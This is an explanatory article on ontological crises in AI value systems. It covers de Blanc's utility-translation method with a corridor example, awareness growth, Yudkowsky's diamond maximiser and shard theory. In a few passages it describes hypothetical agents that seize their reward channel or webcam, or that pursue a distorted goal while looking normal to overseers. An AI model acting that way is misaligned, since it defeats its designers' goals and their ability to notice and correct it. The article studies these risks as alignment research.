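# Explicit utility functions and learned values when an agent's picture of the world changes: which model fits human beings

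## What is an ontological crisis, and what two kinds of agent might face one?

An agent faces an ontological crisis when it has given up the picture of the world its goal refers to, and so no longer has a well-defined goal. The term comes from Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. De Blanc uses "agent" to mean any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal, so people as well as machines can face the problem.

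In 2012, the computer engineer Wei Dai illustrated this with an imaginary robot that finds and collects loose change around its owner's house. Its designers gave it a model of the house in which coins, sofas and tables were basic objects, with school-level physics to describe how they moved and crude psychology to describe the people and pets. They defined the robot's goal in terms of these objects. The robot worked well until a prankster replaced the model with one based on modern particle physics. The goal still required a list of household objects with their shapes and colours, but the new model contained no such list, so the controlling program crashed.

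Nothing in the house had changed, and the new model was more accurate than the old one. The robot's *world model* is the part of it that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. An *ontology* is the set of kinds of things, properties and states that a world model can represent. The robot's ontology had coins and sofas before the prank, and particles and fields after it. De Blanc uses "ontology" for the whole model, but the distinction is useful because a robot can learn a lot about where the coins are without acquiring any new kinds of thing. A *utility function* is a rule that assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers for better states.

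In de Blanc's formal version, O₀ is the set of states in the old ontology and O₁ is the set in the new one. The utility function U assigns a real number to each state in O₀. The agent now regards O₁ as the better model of its surroundings, but U is undefined for states in O₁. Until U is translated, the agent cannot tell a good outcome from a bad one, so it cannot plan towards its goal. De Blanc sketched one method of translation.

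A designer could avoid this by never letting the agent's ontology change, but de Blanc remarks that such an agent is not very powerful. The problem can also arise without deliberate interference, as early as the agent's first model of its environment. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers an agent that starts with no model and has to learn one. Its designer knows that the environment contains certain objects, writes a specification of them into the utility function, and relies on the learned model to contain something that fits. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps searching its environment for a match.

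### Stored goals and learned values

The coin robot has an *explicit utility function*, a stored rule that assigns a number to each state of the agent's world model and that the agent consults when choosing. The robot predicts the result of each available act, looks up the number for each result, and takes the act with the best prospects.

Suppose instead that the makers write no goal into the robot. They let it roam the house and send it a reward signal each time a coin drops into the jar, and a learning procedure strengthens whatever internal activity came just before the reward. After some months, the robot slows down near sofas, reaches for round, shiny things, and steers away from the dog. It collects coins about as well as Wei Dai's robot does, but it contains no rule that scores states of the house. It has *learned values*: dispositions to favour or avoid things, built up by learning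 and spread over many parts of the agent.

Shard theory, a proposal by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, holds that human values are of this sort. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives an example of how one might form. A person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward centre responds. Credit assignment then picks out the thoughts that led up to the moment, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke, and makes similar thoughts more likely in future. The person ends up with a pull towards friendly acts in similar situations, and on this account that pull is all or part of what it is to value friendship.

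The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced an interview with Pope with the question of whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". This contrast combines where an agent's values came from with how they work when it makes a choice, and the two can vary independently. Learning might produce a stored rule that scores outcomes, and a programmer can write a machine that has no such rule. An agent's exposure to Wei Dai's kind of crash depends on how its values work. If its goal is defined in terms that its new world model lacks, the agent has nothing to guide its choices. If its values are many separate dispositions, each with its own trigger, a change of world model might leave some of them working, alter others, or make the whole collection drift, and there is no reason to expect the same result for all of them.

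### What it means to have a utility function

People who argue over whether humans "have a utility function" often mean different things by the phrase. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent can have a utility function without storing it anywhere.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, describes a woman deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. She puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Getting wet is worth 0 to her, staying dry but encumbered 5, and staying dry with her hands free 10. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, because she stays dry but encumbered whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

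She might actually do this calculation. She might also pick up the umbrella out of habit because the sky is grey, and an observer could still fit the same numbers to her choice afterwards. One choice isn't enough to determine the numbers. Utilities of 2, 4 and 8 keep the three outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella then has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. To find out which numbers suit her, an observer has to look at how she chooses among many gambles.

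John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 what such an observer could recover. Their theorem is about preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each. It assumes four things about the chooser, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out in its entry on rivals to expected utility:

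- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries, preferring one or finding them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she mixes A and B, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery, her preference between them stays as it was.

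For any chooser who meets these conditions, there is a function u over outcomes such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also what differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. In 1954 Leonard Savage obtained a similar result without taking probabilities as given. In his version, the chooser's preferences determine both her utilities and her degrees of belief.

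The proof doesn't show what goes on inside her. As the reference article *Decision Theory* puts it, rational choosers "merely act as if they maximize" expected utility. A utility function of this sort is called a *utility representation*. An observer fits it to an agent's choices, whether or not anything inside the agent corresponds to it. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of outcomes, described in fixed terms, so it doesn't determine what her preferences should become once those terms no longer apply.

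Philosophers still disagree about whether the fitted numbers measure a real quantity, such as strength of desire, or are a convenient way to write preferences down. The same dispute exists over degrees of belief. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, contrasts the constructivist, for whom preferences are fundamental and probabilities are a device for describing patterns in them, with the realist, for whom confidence is a psychological quantity that helps to cause preferences. But even a realist about utility need not believe in a stored rule, because strength of desire could be real and still arise from many separate dispositions.

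Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) shows that a description can fit an agent's behavior without describing the mechanism behind it. His robot moves around, scans the scene with a camera, and fires a laser wherever the blue in the image passes a threshold. Anyone watching would say that it wants to rid the world of blue. But if a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot keeps firing at the hologram and ignores the projector. It does the same even after it is given a side module with human-level intelligence and told how holograms work, because its program contains no goal. Alexander calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

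In the comments under the essay, Wei Dai proposed a variant. A second robot behaves just like the first, but it models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot, and has a utility function that penalises every blue cell. He asked what this robot actually wants, given that the world is not such a grid. An observer would fit the same utility representation to both robots, yet if someone replaced their world models with better ones, only the grid robot would have a stored goal to lose. We therefore cannot tell from behaviour in ordinary conditions alone which agents are open to an ontological crisis, and even if a person's choices fit a utility function, that would not show that she is one of them.

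### Three ways for beliefs to change

Most changes of belief do no harm to an agent's goals, even if it has an explicit utility function. In the umbrella example, if a new forecast cuts the chance of rain from 0.6 to 0.2, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 8 and taking it has 5. The woman therefore leaves it, using the same utilities as before. De Blanc distinguishes an agent's uncertainty about which state the world is in, within a model, from its uncertainty about which model is correct. The forecast affects the first kind.

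A child who wants to please Father Christmas loses the object of that goal when she learns that he doesn't exist. Her vocabulary hardly changes, since she can still say what a Father Christmas would be and now believes there are none. If she had a stored rule that gave points for pleasing him, it would still give a score to every state of the world. But the rule would give the same score to every act within her reach, so it would no longer guide her. Her other goals, such as getting presents or her parents' approval, would be unaffected.

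De Blanc had in mind *ontology replacement*, in which the agent drops the old vocabulary of its world model and adopts a new one. His example is an agent whose goal is to keep a room at a steady temperature. If the agent uses classical physics, it can define temperature by the movement of atoms, and define its goal in terms of temperature. If it switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not refer to them at all. The agent may then be unable to ask whether atoms exist, which is different from concluding that they don't, the way a child concludes that there is no Father Christmas.

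The literature does not always distinguish between valuing something that does not exist and valuing something that the agent's new model has no term for. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes ontological crises as cases in which objects we value turn out not to be part of better models. That description covers both Father Christmas and the atoms, but the two cases need different remedies. An agent whose valued object does not exist needs something else to care about, or needs to discover that it already cares about something else. If the new model only lacks the old terms, everything the agent valued may still exist, and the agent needs a way to recognise it.

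Human beings seem to get through many changes in their physical picture of the world without noticing. People who learn that a table is a cloud of particles still want tables. *Embedded Agency* suggests that we can keep our values when our low-level knowledge shifts radically because those values are not defined at the low level. This works as long as the high-level vocabulary stays in use alongside the new one, but the prankster did not let the coin robot keep its old vocabulary.

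Some people find a low-level description of reality disturbing. The reference article *ontology identification*, on how to tie an AI system's goal to the right part of its world model, discusses people who hear that reality is only atoms and the void and wonder where love or free will could fit. It suggests that humans evolved certain mental representations, such as those of other people, along with desires attached to them, and that picturing a heap of atoms does not trigger those desires. The parallel with a machine that cannot find its coins is an analogy, and the article offers no observations of people to support it.

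### How people came into the discussion

De Blanc wrote at the end of his paper that human beings also confront ontological crises, and that we should find out what cognitive algorithms they use to resolve them. He was interested partly because anyone who wants to build agents that serve human values would benefit from knowing how people re-interpret those values when their own ontology changes.

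The wiki of LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place, gives a possible example of an ontological crisis. A believer loses faith in God, finds that goals drawn from the old view of life have become obsolete or even senseless, and must rebuild a set of preferences to suit the new view. Wei Dai doubted that this was an ontological crisis, or at least a severe one. It is an example of *belief loss*, in which a person gives up a belief that had supported some of their values. Its great advantage over examples involving robots and quantum thermostats is that it happens to many people who can describe it.

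The wiki entry describes the believer as though he had one structure of goals that rested on one belief. A reader who replied to Wei Dai under Alexander's essay suggested that humans seem to be moved by pleasure and pain, which no better model can show to be unreal, and that they are not agents with a fixed model of the world. Another commenter thought humans are different because they can be asked what they want. Faced with some weird change of ontology, he would say that he had guesses about what he really wanted but would like to defer to a smarter version of himself. These are conjectures by people reflecting on their own minds, and they conflict with one another at least as much as with the wiki.

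So the question is partly empirical. When a person's picture of the world changes, do their values behave like a stored function that has lost its inputs, or like a set of learned dispositions, some of which never depended on the lost belief? If the human evidence favours one of these models, how far does that finding apply to AI systems, which also acquire their dispositions by training but have neither a human brain nor a human upbringing?

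## Why does an explicit utility function fail when its ontology is replaced, and can it be repaired?

An agent with an explicit utility function U ranks its acts by expected utility, so it needs a probability and a utility for each state that might follow. Once it has adopted the new ontology O₁, it assigns probabilities to states in O₁, but U has values only for states in the old ontology, O₀. The agent therefore cannot calculate the expected utility of any act. More evidence won't help, because it would change the probabilities without giving U values for the states in O₁.

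What happens next depends on how the agent fills in the missing values. If it has no procedure for doing so, it has no value for any outcome, as with the coin robot. This is different from valuing every outcome at zero. If a programmer told the machine to treat missing values as zero, every act would tie and the machine would pick one arbitrarily. A machine in either condition might not stop, because a large program contains parts with small targets of their own, such as a routine that frees memory or one that speeds up code. These might keep running and end up determining what the machine does.

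There may also be several ways to fill the gap that fit the old function equally well. Suppose a Newtonian agent wants people to be happy for as long as possible, and then accepts special relativity, in which clocks in relative motion measure different amounts of time. A traveller at 98 per cent of the speed of light ages ten years while clocks on Earth record about fifty. If the goal counts Earth time, the agent has a reason to put happy people on fast ships, because each lifetime then counts about five times as much. If the goal counts each person's own time up to some fixed date on Earth, the agent has a reason to keep everyone still. Both versions agree with the old goal as long as people move slowly, which covers every case the designer had in mind.

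The agent may also settle on a translation that makes all its calculations work again but gives it the wrong goal. It would get no warning, because the old function has no values for the new states that could contradict the translation. A bigger mistake isn't always more dangerous. If the new goal depends only on things the agent can't affect, the agent will probably do little, although it might put a lot of effort into remote chances of affecting them. If the new goal is wholly alien, people may notice that something is wrong. If it is a distorted version of the old goal, the agent's behaviour may look normal for a long time, giving people no reason to intervene. The best hope then is that the distortion is small enough to leave intact any precautions the designers wrote into the original function.

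### De Blanc's translation method

De Blanc tried to derive a translation from the two models' predictions. He worked with *finite state models*, in which the agent never observes the state of the world directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and that state produces an observation. For a model with n states, an n × n transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability that action x moves the world from one state to another. An output matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Each column of these matrices is a probability distribution. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new ontologies.

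He then looks for a map φ from O₁ to O₀. The map goes from new states to old ones because U only accepts old states. It is stochastic, meaning it turns a new state into a probability distribution over old states. The new utility function, U∘φ, applies φ first and then U, so the utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities under that distribution.

De Blanc puts three conditions on φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure under different names, φ should match each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly do so. He argues that the last condition matters in practice because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other.

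To measure how well a candidate does, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse despite the notation. He then checks whether each model can stand in for the other. To predict the effect of action x in the new model using the old one, the agent translates its current state into old terms with φ, applies T₀ˣ, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. If the translation is good, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ will be close to T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should lead the agent to expect the same observations.

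"Close" here means having a low Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is the sum of p(i) × log(p(i)/q(i)) over all outcomes i. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows when q gives little probability to something that p makes likely. De Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns, writes D for the total, and chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

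Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The output terms here follow his explanation in words. His printed formula includes an extra map in each of these terms, and the matrices' dimensions do not match.

This sum does not include utility. The agent finds the best match between two predictive models and then transfers its values from one to the other. De Blanc imagined that a programmer would specify a utility function for one comprehensible ontology and have it translated automatically to a family of others before switching the agent on. The agent would then start with a complete utility function, provided that the family contained every ontology it would ever adopt.

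### The corridor with a fifth square

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function is U = (0, 0, 0, 1). Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

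He started a simple hill-climbing program, which makes small changes and keeps those that lower the sum, from random initial values. It found several local optima. The best result from ten runs was this φ, where each column shows how a new square translates into old ones:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
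| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end squares match the old end squares, the squares next to them also match, and the new middle square is about half old square 2 and half old square 3.

No map could make the two corridors agree perfectly. An agent that steps right from new square 3 arrives at new square 4. If it predicts this move with the old model, φ maps new square 3 to old square 2 or 3 with roughly equal probability, the step leads to old square 3 or 4, and φ⁻¹ maps that result back to the new corridor. Multiplying the published matrices gives a probability of about 0.36 for the correct square and 0.50 for new square 5. The divergence for this column is about 1.02, using natural logarithms. At the right-hand wall, the translated prediction is exactly right and contributes nothing to the sum.

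De Blanc says that translating from one ontology to the other and back comes close to leaving every state where it was. This is a fair description of the end squares, but it overstates how well the middle is preserved. If the agent translates new square 3 into old terms and back, the probability of returning to square 3 is only 0.276, less than for square 2 or square 4.

None of this matters for the original goal. The new utility of each square is the average of the old utilities, weighted by the numbers in its column. With U = (0, 0, 0, 1), only the bottom row counts, so the new utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor, the outcome de Blanc thought most plausible. He thought it barely plausible that the agent might instead stand one step short of the end because the corridor was longer than expected.

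Suppose the goal had been the third square, U = (0, 0, 1, 0). De Blanc didn't try this, but the new utility function would be the third row of his published φ, (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so the agent goes to the fourth square. In the old corridor, the third square from the left was also the square next to the right end. These are different squares in the new corridor, and U doesn't specify which one the designer cared about. If there is a charging point on the third square from the left, the agent will wait beside it indefinitely and assign itself full utility.

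If the designer did mean the square next to the right end, the agent's first choice is correct, but its utilities are still wrong. It values the middle square at 0.496, when that square should be worth nothing. Given a choice between the middle square for certain and a 45 per cent chance of the fourth square, with a worthless square otherwise, the agent would take the middle square, but the designer would want it to gamble.

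The original goal survives because the right end looks different from everywhere else, so the agent's observations identify the matching place in the new ontology. The two inner squares look alike, and the agent can tell them apart only by counting steps to the walls. The discovery changed those counts. The test therefore succeeded partly because the agent could recognise its goal by sight.

### What the method leaves open

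De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it applied only to a certain class of ontologies and was not computationally tractable for large ones. Even two models with a thousand states each would need a million entries in both φ and φ⁻¹. He left open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, the two models use time steps of different lengths, or the states are continuous. He also wondered whether it might be better to start with a single model that has utilities for only some of its states and let the agent generalise to the rest.

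More computing power wouldn't remove every difficulty. Suppose an agent can flip a switch outside a sealed room but can never see whether the lamp inside is lit. Its old model has two states, on and off. Flipping the switch changes the state, waiting doesn't, and the agent's observation is always the same. The new model also has two states, with the same structure. The old states can be matched to the new ones in two ways, and both give a total divergence of zero. If the agent wants the lamp on, one matching implies that it should flip the switch and the other implies that it shouldn't. An extra rule could break the tie by matching the agent's beliefs about the current state, but de Blanc's sum has no such term.

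Using U∘φ can also lose the shape of a goal. Suppose an agent on a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, prefers higher numbers, then learns that the line has a hundred positions, ten for each old one. If φ sends each new position to the old one that contained it, the new utility function is a staircase, and the agent has no reason to go past position 90. A smooth slope seems closer to the original goal. De Blanc's φ can blur the steps because it can spread a new state over several old ones, as it did with the middle of the corridor. Whether a slope is better depends on what the goal was for, and the designer would have to supply that as a further preference about how to extend preferences.

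A scientist might also object that the method ignores what people usually know about how a new theory relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for adding velocities that reduce to the Newtonian rule at low speeds. An agent that changed its ontology because of its own experiments would often have a partial φ already. But as the case of happy travellers shows, a mapping that works perfectly for low speeds can leave the agent's goal undecided for high ones.

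### Why adding possibilities is easier

Decision theorists have studied a milder change, called *awareness growth*, in which an agent comes to consider possibilities it had overlooked or could not have conceived. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) define a state as a complete list of which consequence each available act would have. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9, including the original four. If it discovers a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8, because each original state splits in two.

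Their historical examples are syphilis, which for Europeans was a new consequence of sex, and the nuclear chain reaction, which was a new way of producing two familiar things, electricity and explosions.

Karni and Vierø assume the agent satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility at each level of awareness, and add conditions that link one level to the next. *Invariant risk preferences* requires the agent to keep its ranking of lotteries over the consequences it already knew. *Awareness consistency*, which covers new consequences, requires the agent to keep its preferences between acts that differ only in the old states. They prove that such an agent keeps its old utilities and the relative probabilities of the old states.

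For example, suppose four states have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The agent discovers a third consequence and gives the five new states a combined probability of 0.2. The old states must then shrink to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08, so the first is still four times as likely as the last. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules states out and their probability moves to those that remain. This rule is called "reverse Bayesianism" because probability moves from the old states to the new ones, with each old state losing the same fraction of its probability.

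The theory doesn't determine how much total probability the agent should give to the new states, and the agent's old preferences don't determine the value of a new consequence. A European who had just heard of syphilis would keep all her comparisons between outcomes she already knew, but would still have to work out how bad syphilis was. According to Karni and Vierø, the agent keeps its risk attitudes and its beliefs about relative likelihoods in the original state space.

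Even the part about beliefs is disputed. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that reverse Bayesianism cannot be a general requirement of rationality, because a new idea can be evidence about old ones. Nineteenth-century physicists had not considered special relativity. Once Einstein brought it to their attention, they could rationally change the ratios between the probabilities they gave to propositions they had already entertained. Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic ends as given, however, so they offer no rule for revising those ends.

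Steele and Stefánsson also distinguish two ways awareness can grow. A tenant deciding whether to buy a flat realises that her landlord might sell the one she rents. This is an *expansion*, because it adds a possibility that her old list excluded. Then she realises that interest rates might rise. This is a *refinement*, because it divides her existing possibilities into finer ones. They mention that awareness might also lose old possibilities, but set those cases aside.

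Replacing an ontology is hard because it deletes old consequences. Karni and Vierø's condition on risk preferences applies only to lotteries over consequences that appear in both the old and new sets. An expansion keeps every old consequence, so all the old utilities carry over. If the new ontology shares no consequences with the old one, there are no such lotteries, so the condition doesn't constrain the new preferences, and an agent could satisfy it while reversing everything it used to care about.

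In a refinement, the agent also doesn't have to estimate φ. Each new state is an old state with some detail added, so the agent can delete the detail and apply U. De Blanc's agent had to estimate φ because nobody told it how the two corridors were related. If it had learned that builders had added a square between the second and the third, it would know that its old third square was now the fourth. Instead, it learned only that the corridor had five squares all along, and there is no fact about which one is extra.

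Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) come a little closer to modelling replacement by letting the discovery of new consequences rule out states that the agent had thought possible. But the agent can still describe a state with zero probability, and its utility function can still score it. This is the position of a child who stops believing in Father Christmas, but not of an agent whose new physics has no atoms.

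### Goals defined over percepts

One possible repair is to define the agent's goals over something that stays the same when its world model changes, rather than over things in the model. De Blanc considers using percepts, the inputs that reach the agent's sensors. The agent can still recognise the same signals whatever it comes to believe about atoms or fields. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, works this way. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its observations and rewards, and chooses actions to maximise the values arriving on its reward channel. Its goal stays well defined even if it replaces one hypothesis with a completely different one.

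The drawback is that designers rarely care about the signal itself, which they use as a proxy for some change they want in the world. An agent that maximises the signal has a reason to take control of whatever produces it. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory and wanted to put the external changes directly into the utility function. He noted that humans and other animals also rely on something like reinforcement learning, though not entirely.

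Better sensors would not solve this problem. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an AIXI agent that has a webcam and the goal of seeing pictures of diamonds. The agent could satisfy that goal by building a device that seizes the webcam and feeds it pictures, without making any diamonds. Designers may also still have to translate a goal defined over percepts, because the old signals may stop arriving if someone replaces the camera with a different kind of sensor.

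### The diamond maximiser

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) asks for a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible if run on a computer far larger than anyone could build. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it seems easy to define, whereas a failure to write down human values might only show how complicated they are. He defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and an amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four others.

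The definition protects the goal against changes in physics that its author already knew about. "Any number of neutrons" settles whether the heavier isotope carbon-14 counts as carbon. A designer who had never heard of neutrons could not have included that phrase. Yudkowsky also uses relativity's Minkowskian interval, the time that a clock travelling with the atoms would record, to measure how long they stay bonded. This settles the kind of question that the Newtonian agent could not answer about its happy travellers.

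The Arbital article separates two things the designer might not know. One is what diamonds are ultimately made of, since quarks might turn out to be made of something else. The other is how the agent's world model represents diamonds, which the designer might not know even if physics were complete. AIXI shows how bad the second problem can be. Its hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict its inputs. One of them might contain a detailed simulation of every atom nearby, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it.

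Yudkowsky then tries fixing the representation in advance. His imaginary agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of classical atoms, so a simple routine can count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours in any future it predicts. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't adopt quantum physics, because none of its hypotheses describe a quantum universe. The simplest explanation left is that it lives in an atomic universe where a gigantic computer simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what the agent would do.

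This agent never has de Blanc's problem, because it keeps its ontology and its utility function has a value for every state it can conceive of, but it still fails to make diamonds. Keeping the ontology fixed therefore moves the failure from the agent's goals to its beliefs. Yudkowsky observes that an agent that gives no probability to universes made of quarks behaves just like one that believes in them but doesn't care what happens in them.

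Yudkowsky wants an agent that would learn about nuclei and conclude that "carbon" had meant nuclei with six protons all along. He calls this *utility rebinding* and says there are no candidate formulas for it. De Blanc's formula is arguably a candidate for small finite models, but nobody has extended it to anything like chemistry. Yudkowsky expects the problem to arise long before an AI discovers new physics, because an agent that merely finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds would also have to find its goal again. He suggests restricting the agent's hypotheses to a language in which people could search for categories, then identifying diamond by its structure or as the cause of certain labelled pictures. If the agent were unsure, it could ask its programmers, but it would then have to keep track of what a programmer was through the same changes.

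Rebinding may also require a decision about values. After learning about neutrons, an agent whose goal just mentions carbon has to decide whether carbon-14 qualifies. Yudkowsky compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees. If we used to value whole people and then learn that minds have parts, we have to decide what to do about creatures with some of the parts, and knowing more about chimpanzee brains doesn't settle that. The later discussion around *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle about where the information about values would come from if the right translation depended on human values but a system could learn it from human answers to purely factual questions.

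Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, argues that people have treated several problems as one. If the new model just describes the same things in more detail, a simple reduction may be enough. In other cases, the old category corresponds to many different underlying structures, or the two theories share no terms for comparing them. The context can also change while the level of detail stays the same, as when a gesture that is harmless in one culture is an insult in another. Pärnpuu also discusses goals that refer to nothing, such as finding a sister who does not exist. A method that handles one of these cases may be useless for another, so there is reason to doubt that any single φ will work for all of them.

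The sharpest criticism comes from a commenter on the Arbital article, who thinks the diamond example creates much of the problem by tempting people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. The commenter finds it more plausible that an AI would learn what "programmer" means from its perceptions, and could use the same learning process to update the concept when its model of physics changed. The commenter reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had a similar response, but agrees that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem. Turner later used diamonds as the goal for an agent that acquires its values through training, without a written definition.

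If the critic is right, the diamond maximiser has little relevance to agents that learn their concepts. It is still very informative about agents with an explicit utility function on a fixed ontology, a design the commenter considers a dead end.

### Rescuing a utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* considers people who discover that something they value has parts. In its example, we value warmth for its own sake and want the world itself to be warm. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. We picture the particles, feel no warmth, and conclude that the universe contains no real heat. Yudkowsky thinks we should instead conclude that heat exists and consists of this motion. By default, if X turns out to be made of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X.

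He presents this as advice, not as a description of how people do respond. He also concedes that consistency alone doesn't require it, since a person could consistently give up caring about warmth altogether or care about moving particles. He is addressing someone who is still confused, and argues that it would be odd to end up valuing nothing because physics didn't match our mental pictures. One test is to ask what we would have valued if we had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told us to be upset about it.

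The default is harder to apply if X turns out to be two things. Suppose we had valued the heat of fires and the heat of chilli peppers as one kind of warmth, then learned that they came from different processes. We might decide to value both processes, or the discovery might change how we felt about one of them. The default doesn't determine which, so an agent that needed a number for every state would have no way to assign one.

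Another complication arises if the old value included a false theory. People once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. If someone had valued caloric itself, it would make more sense for them to go back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and start again from there. Transferring the value to the most similar thing that does exist, perhaps electricity, seems absurd. Yudkowsky discusses a person who believes that goodness is whatever God wants and then stops believing in God. She could despair, attach her theory to the closest thing to a God she can find, or return to the moral feelings she had before she adopted the theory and work out how they apply to the world as she now sees it. He finds the last option the most appealing and calls it "rewind and rescue".

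Rewinding could also remove values that people would want to keep, because some of them may have come from the mistaken theory. Yudkowsky mentions that Christian theology seems to have helped opposition to slavery grow. Someone who discarded every moral conclusion reached through a false belief might lose that opposition too. Yudkowsky leaves open how much of a person's explicit moral theory to preserve, and says the answer may depend on what each option turns out to produce.

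Not every agent can rewind, either. A person who gives up divine command theory still has the emotions and intuitions she had before she adopted it, and they respond to other people whether or not she has a theory of why they should. The coin robot's designers gave it only one function, defined on one ontology, so if it went back past that function it would have no values to start again from. Yudkowsky remarks in the same article that human beings do not have utility functions in the sense of coherent preferences, so even the phrase "rescuing the utility function" needs reinterpreting. His remedy works for people only if some of their values never depended on the explicit theory they have lost.

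## What happens to values that were learned rather than written down?

Shard theory, which Pope and Turner set out in 2022, is the most developed account of learned values. It suggests how people could come to have values that never depended on an explicit theory. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, describes it as a research programme on how a learning agent's rewards relate to the values it ends up with. Udell applies it both to people and to AI systems trained by *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward.

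### How reward produces a shard

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. The regions that do most of our thinking start life with little built-in knowledge. These regions learn a world model by predicting the next sensory input and correcting their errors, a process called *self-supervised learning* in machine learning. The genome also builds simple reward circuits that respond to things like sugar on the tongue. Pope told AXRP that he doesn't think people are blank slates, since the genome also sets reflexes and can tune the reward circuits. Other researchers think that much more of what people value is inborn.

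Shard theory's standard example is a baby who tastes juice. The sugar sets off a reward circuit, and credit assignment strengthens the activity that came just before, such as reaching for the pouch. At first, this produces little more than a reflex when she sees a pouch. As her world model improves, she can represent juice that she can't see, and the reward starts to strengthen other activity that led to it, such as turning round to look for the pouch. Eventually she has a juice-shard, a group of tendencies that steer her towards juice in situations like those where she has had it before.

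The reward circuit can stay crude throughout. It detects sugar and has no concept of a pouch, a kitchen or a parent who can open the fridge. The baby acquires those concepts through other learning, and credit assignment attaches tendencies to them. New things can also become rewarding. If a trainer always makes a certain sound before giving a dog a treat, the sound eventually works as a reward by itself.

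Pope calls reward "the chisel that shapes those values", not the thing the agent values. The baby ends up wanting juice rather than activity in her reward circuits. The same distinction explains why an adult might refuse a drug that he knows would give him intense pleasure. He already cares about his friends, his work and his health, and he can see what addiction would do to them.

Critics accept that a trained agent need not pursue reward, but think a very capable AI is more likely to. They argue that if its designers train it on an enormous range of tasks, few goals other than reward will fit all of them, so training will tend to favour agents that pursue reward directly. This is an objection to Pope and Turner's view of which values an agent will acquire, but an agent that learned to pursue reward could still do so through many separate dispositions.

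### How shards influence a choice

On Pope and Turner's account, an agent has one world model and one planning process, and all its shards act on them. Suppose the baby thinks of crawling to the table, and her world model predicts that there will be juice there. Pope and Turner say that the juice-shard "bids" for this plan, meaning that it becomes active in whatever way has made juice-getting plans more likely to go ahead in the past, for example by bringing back a memory of drinking juice. The shard does no planning of its own. If calling up a picture of a pouch has never helped such plans go ahead, the shard is no more likely to produce that picture than any other random thought.

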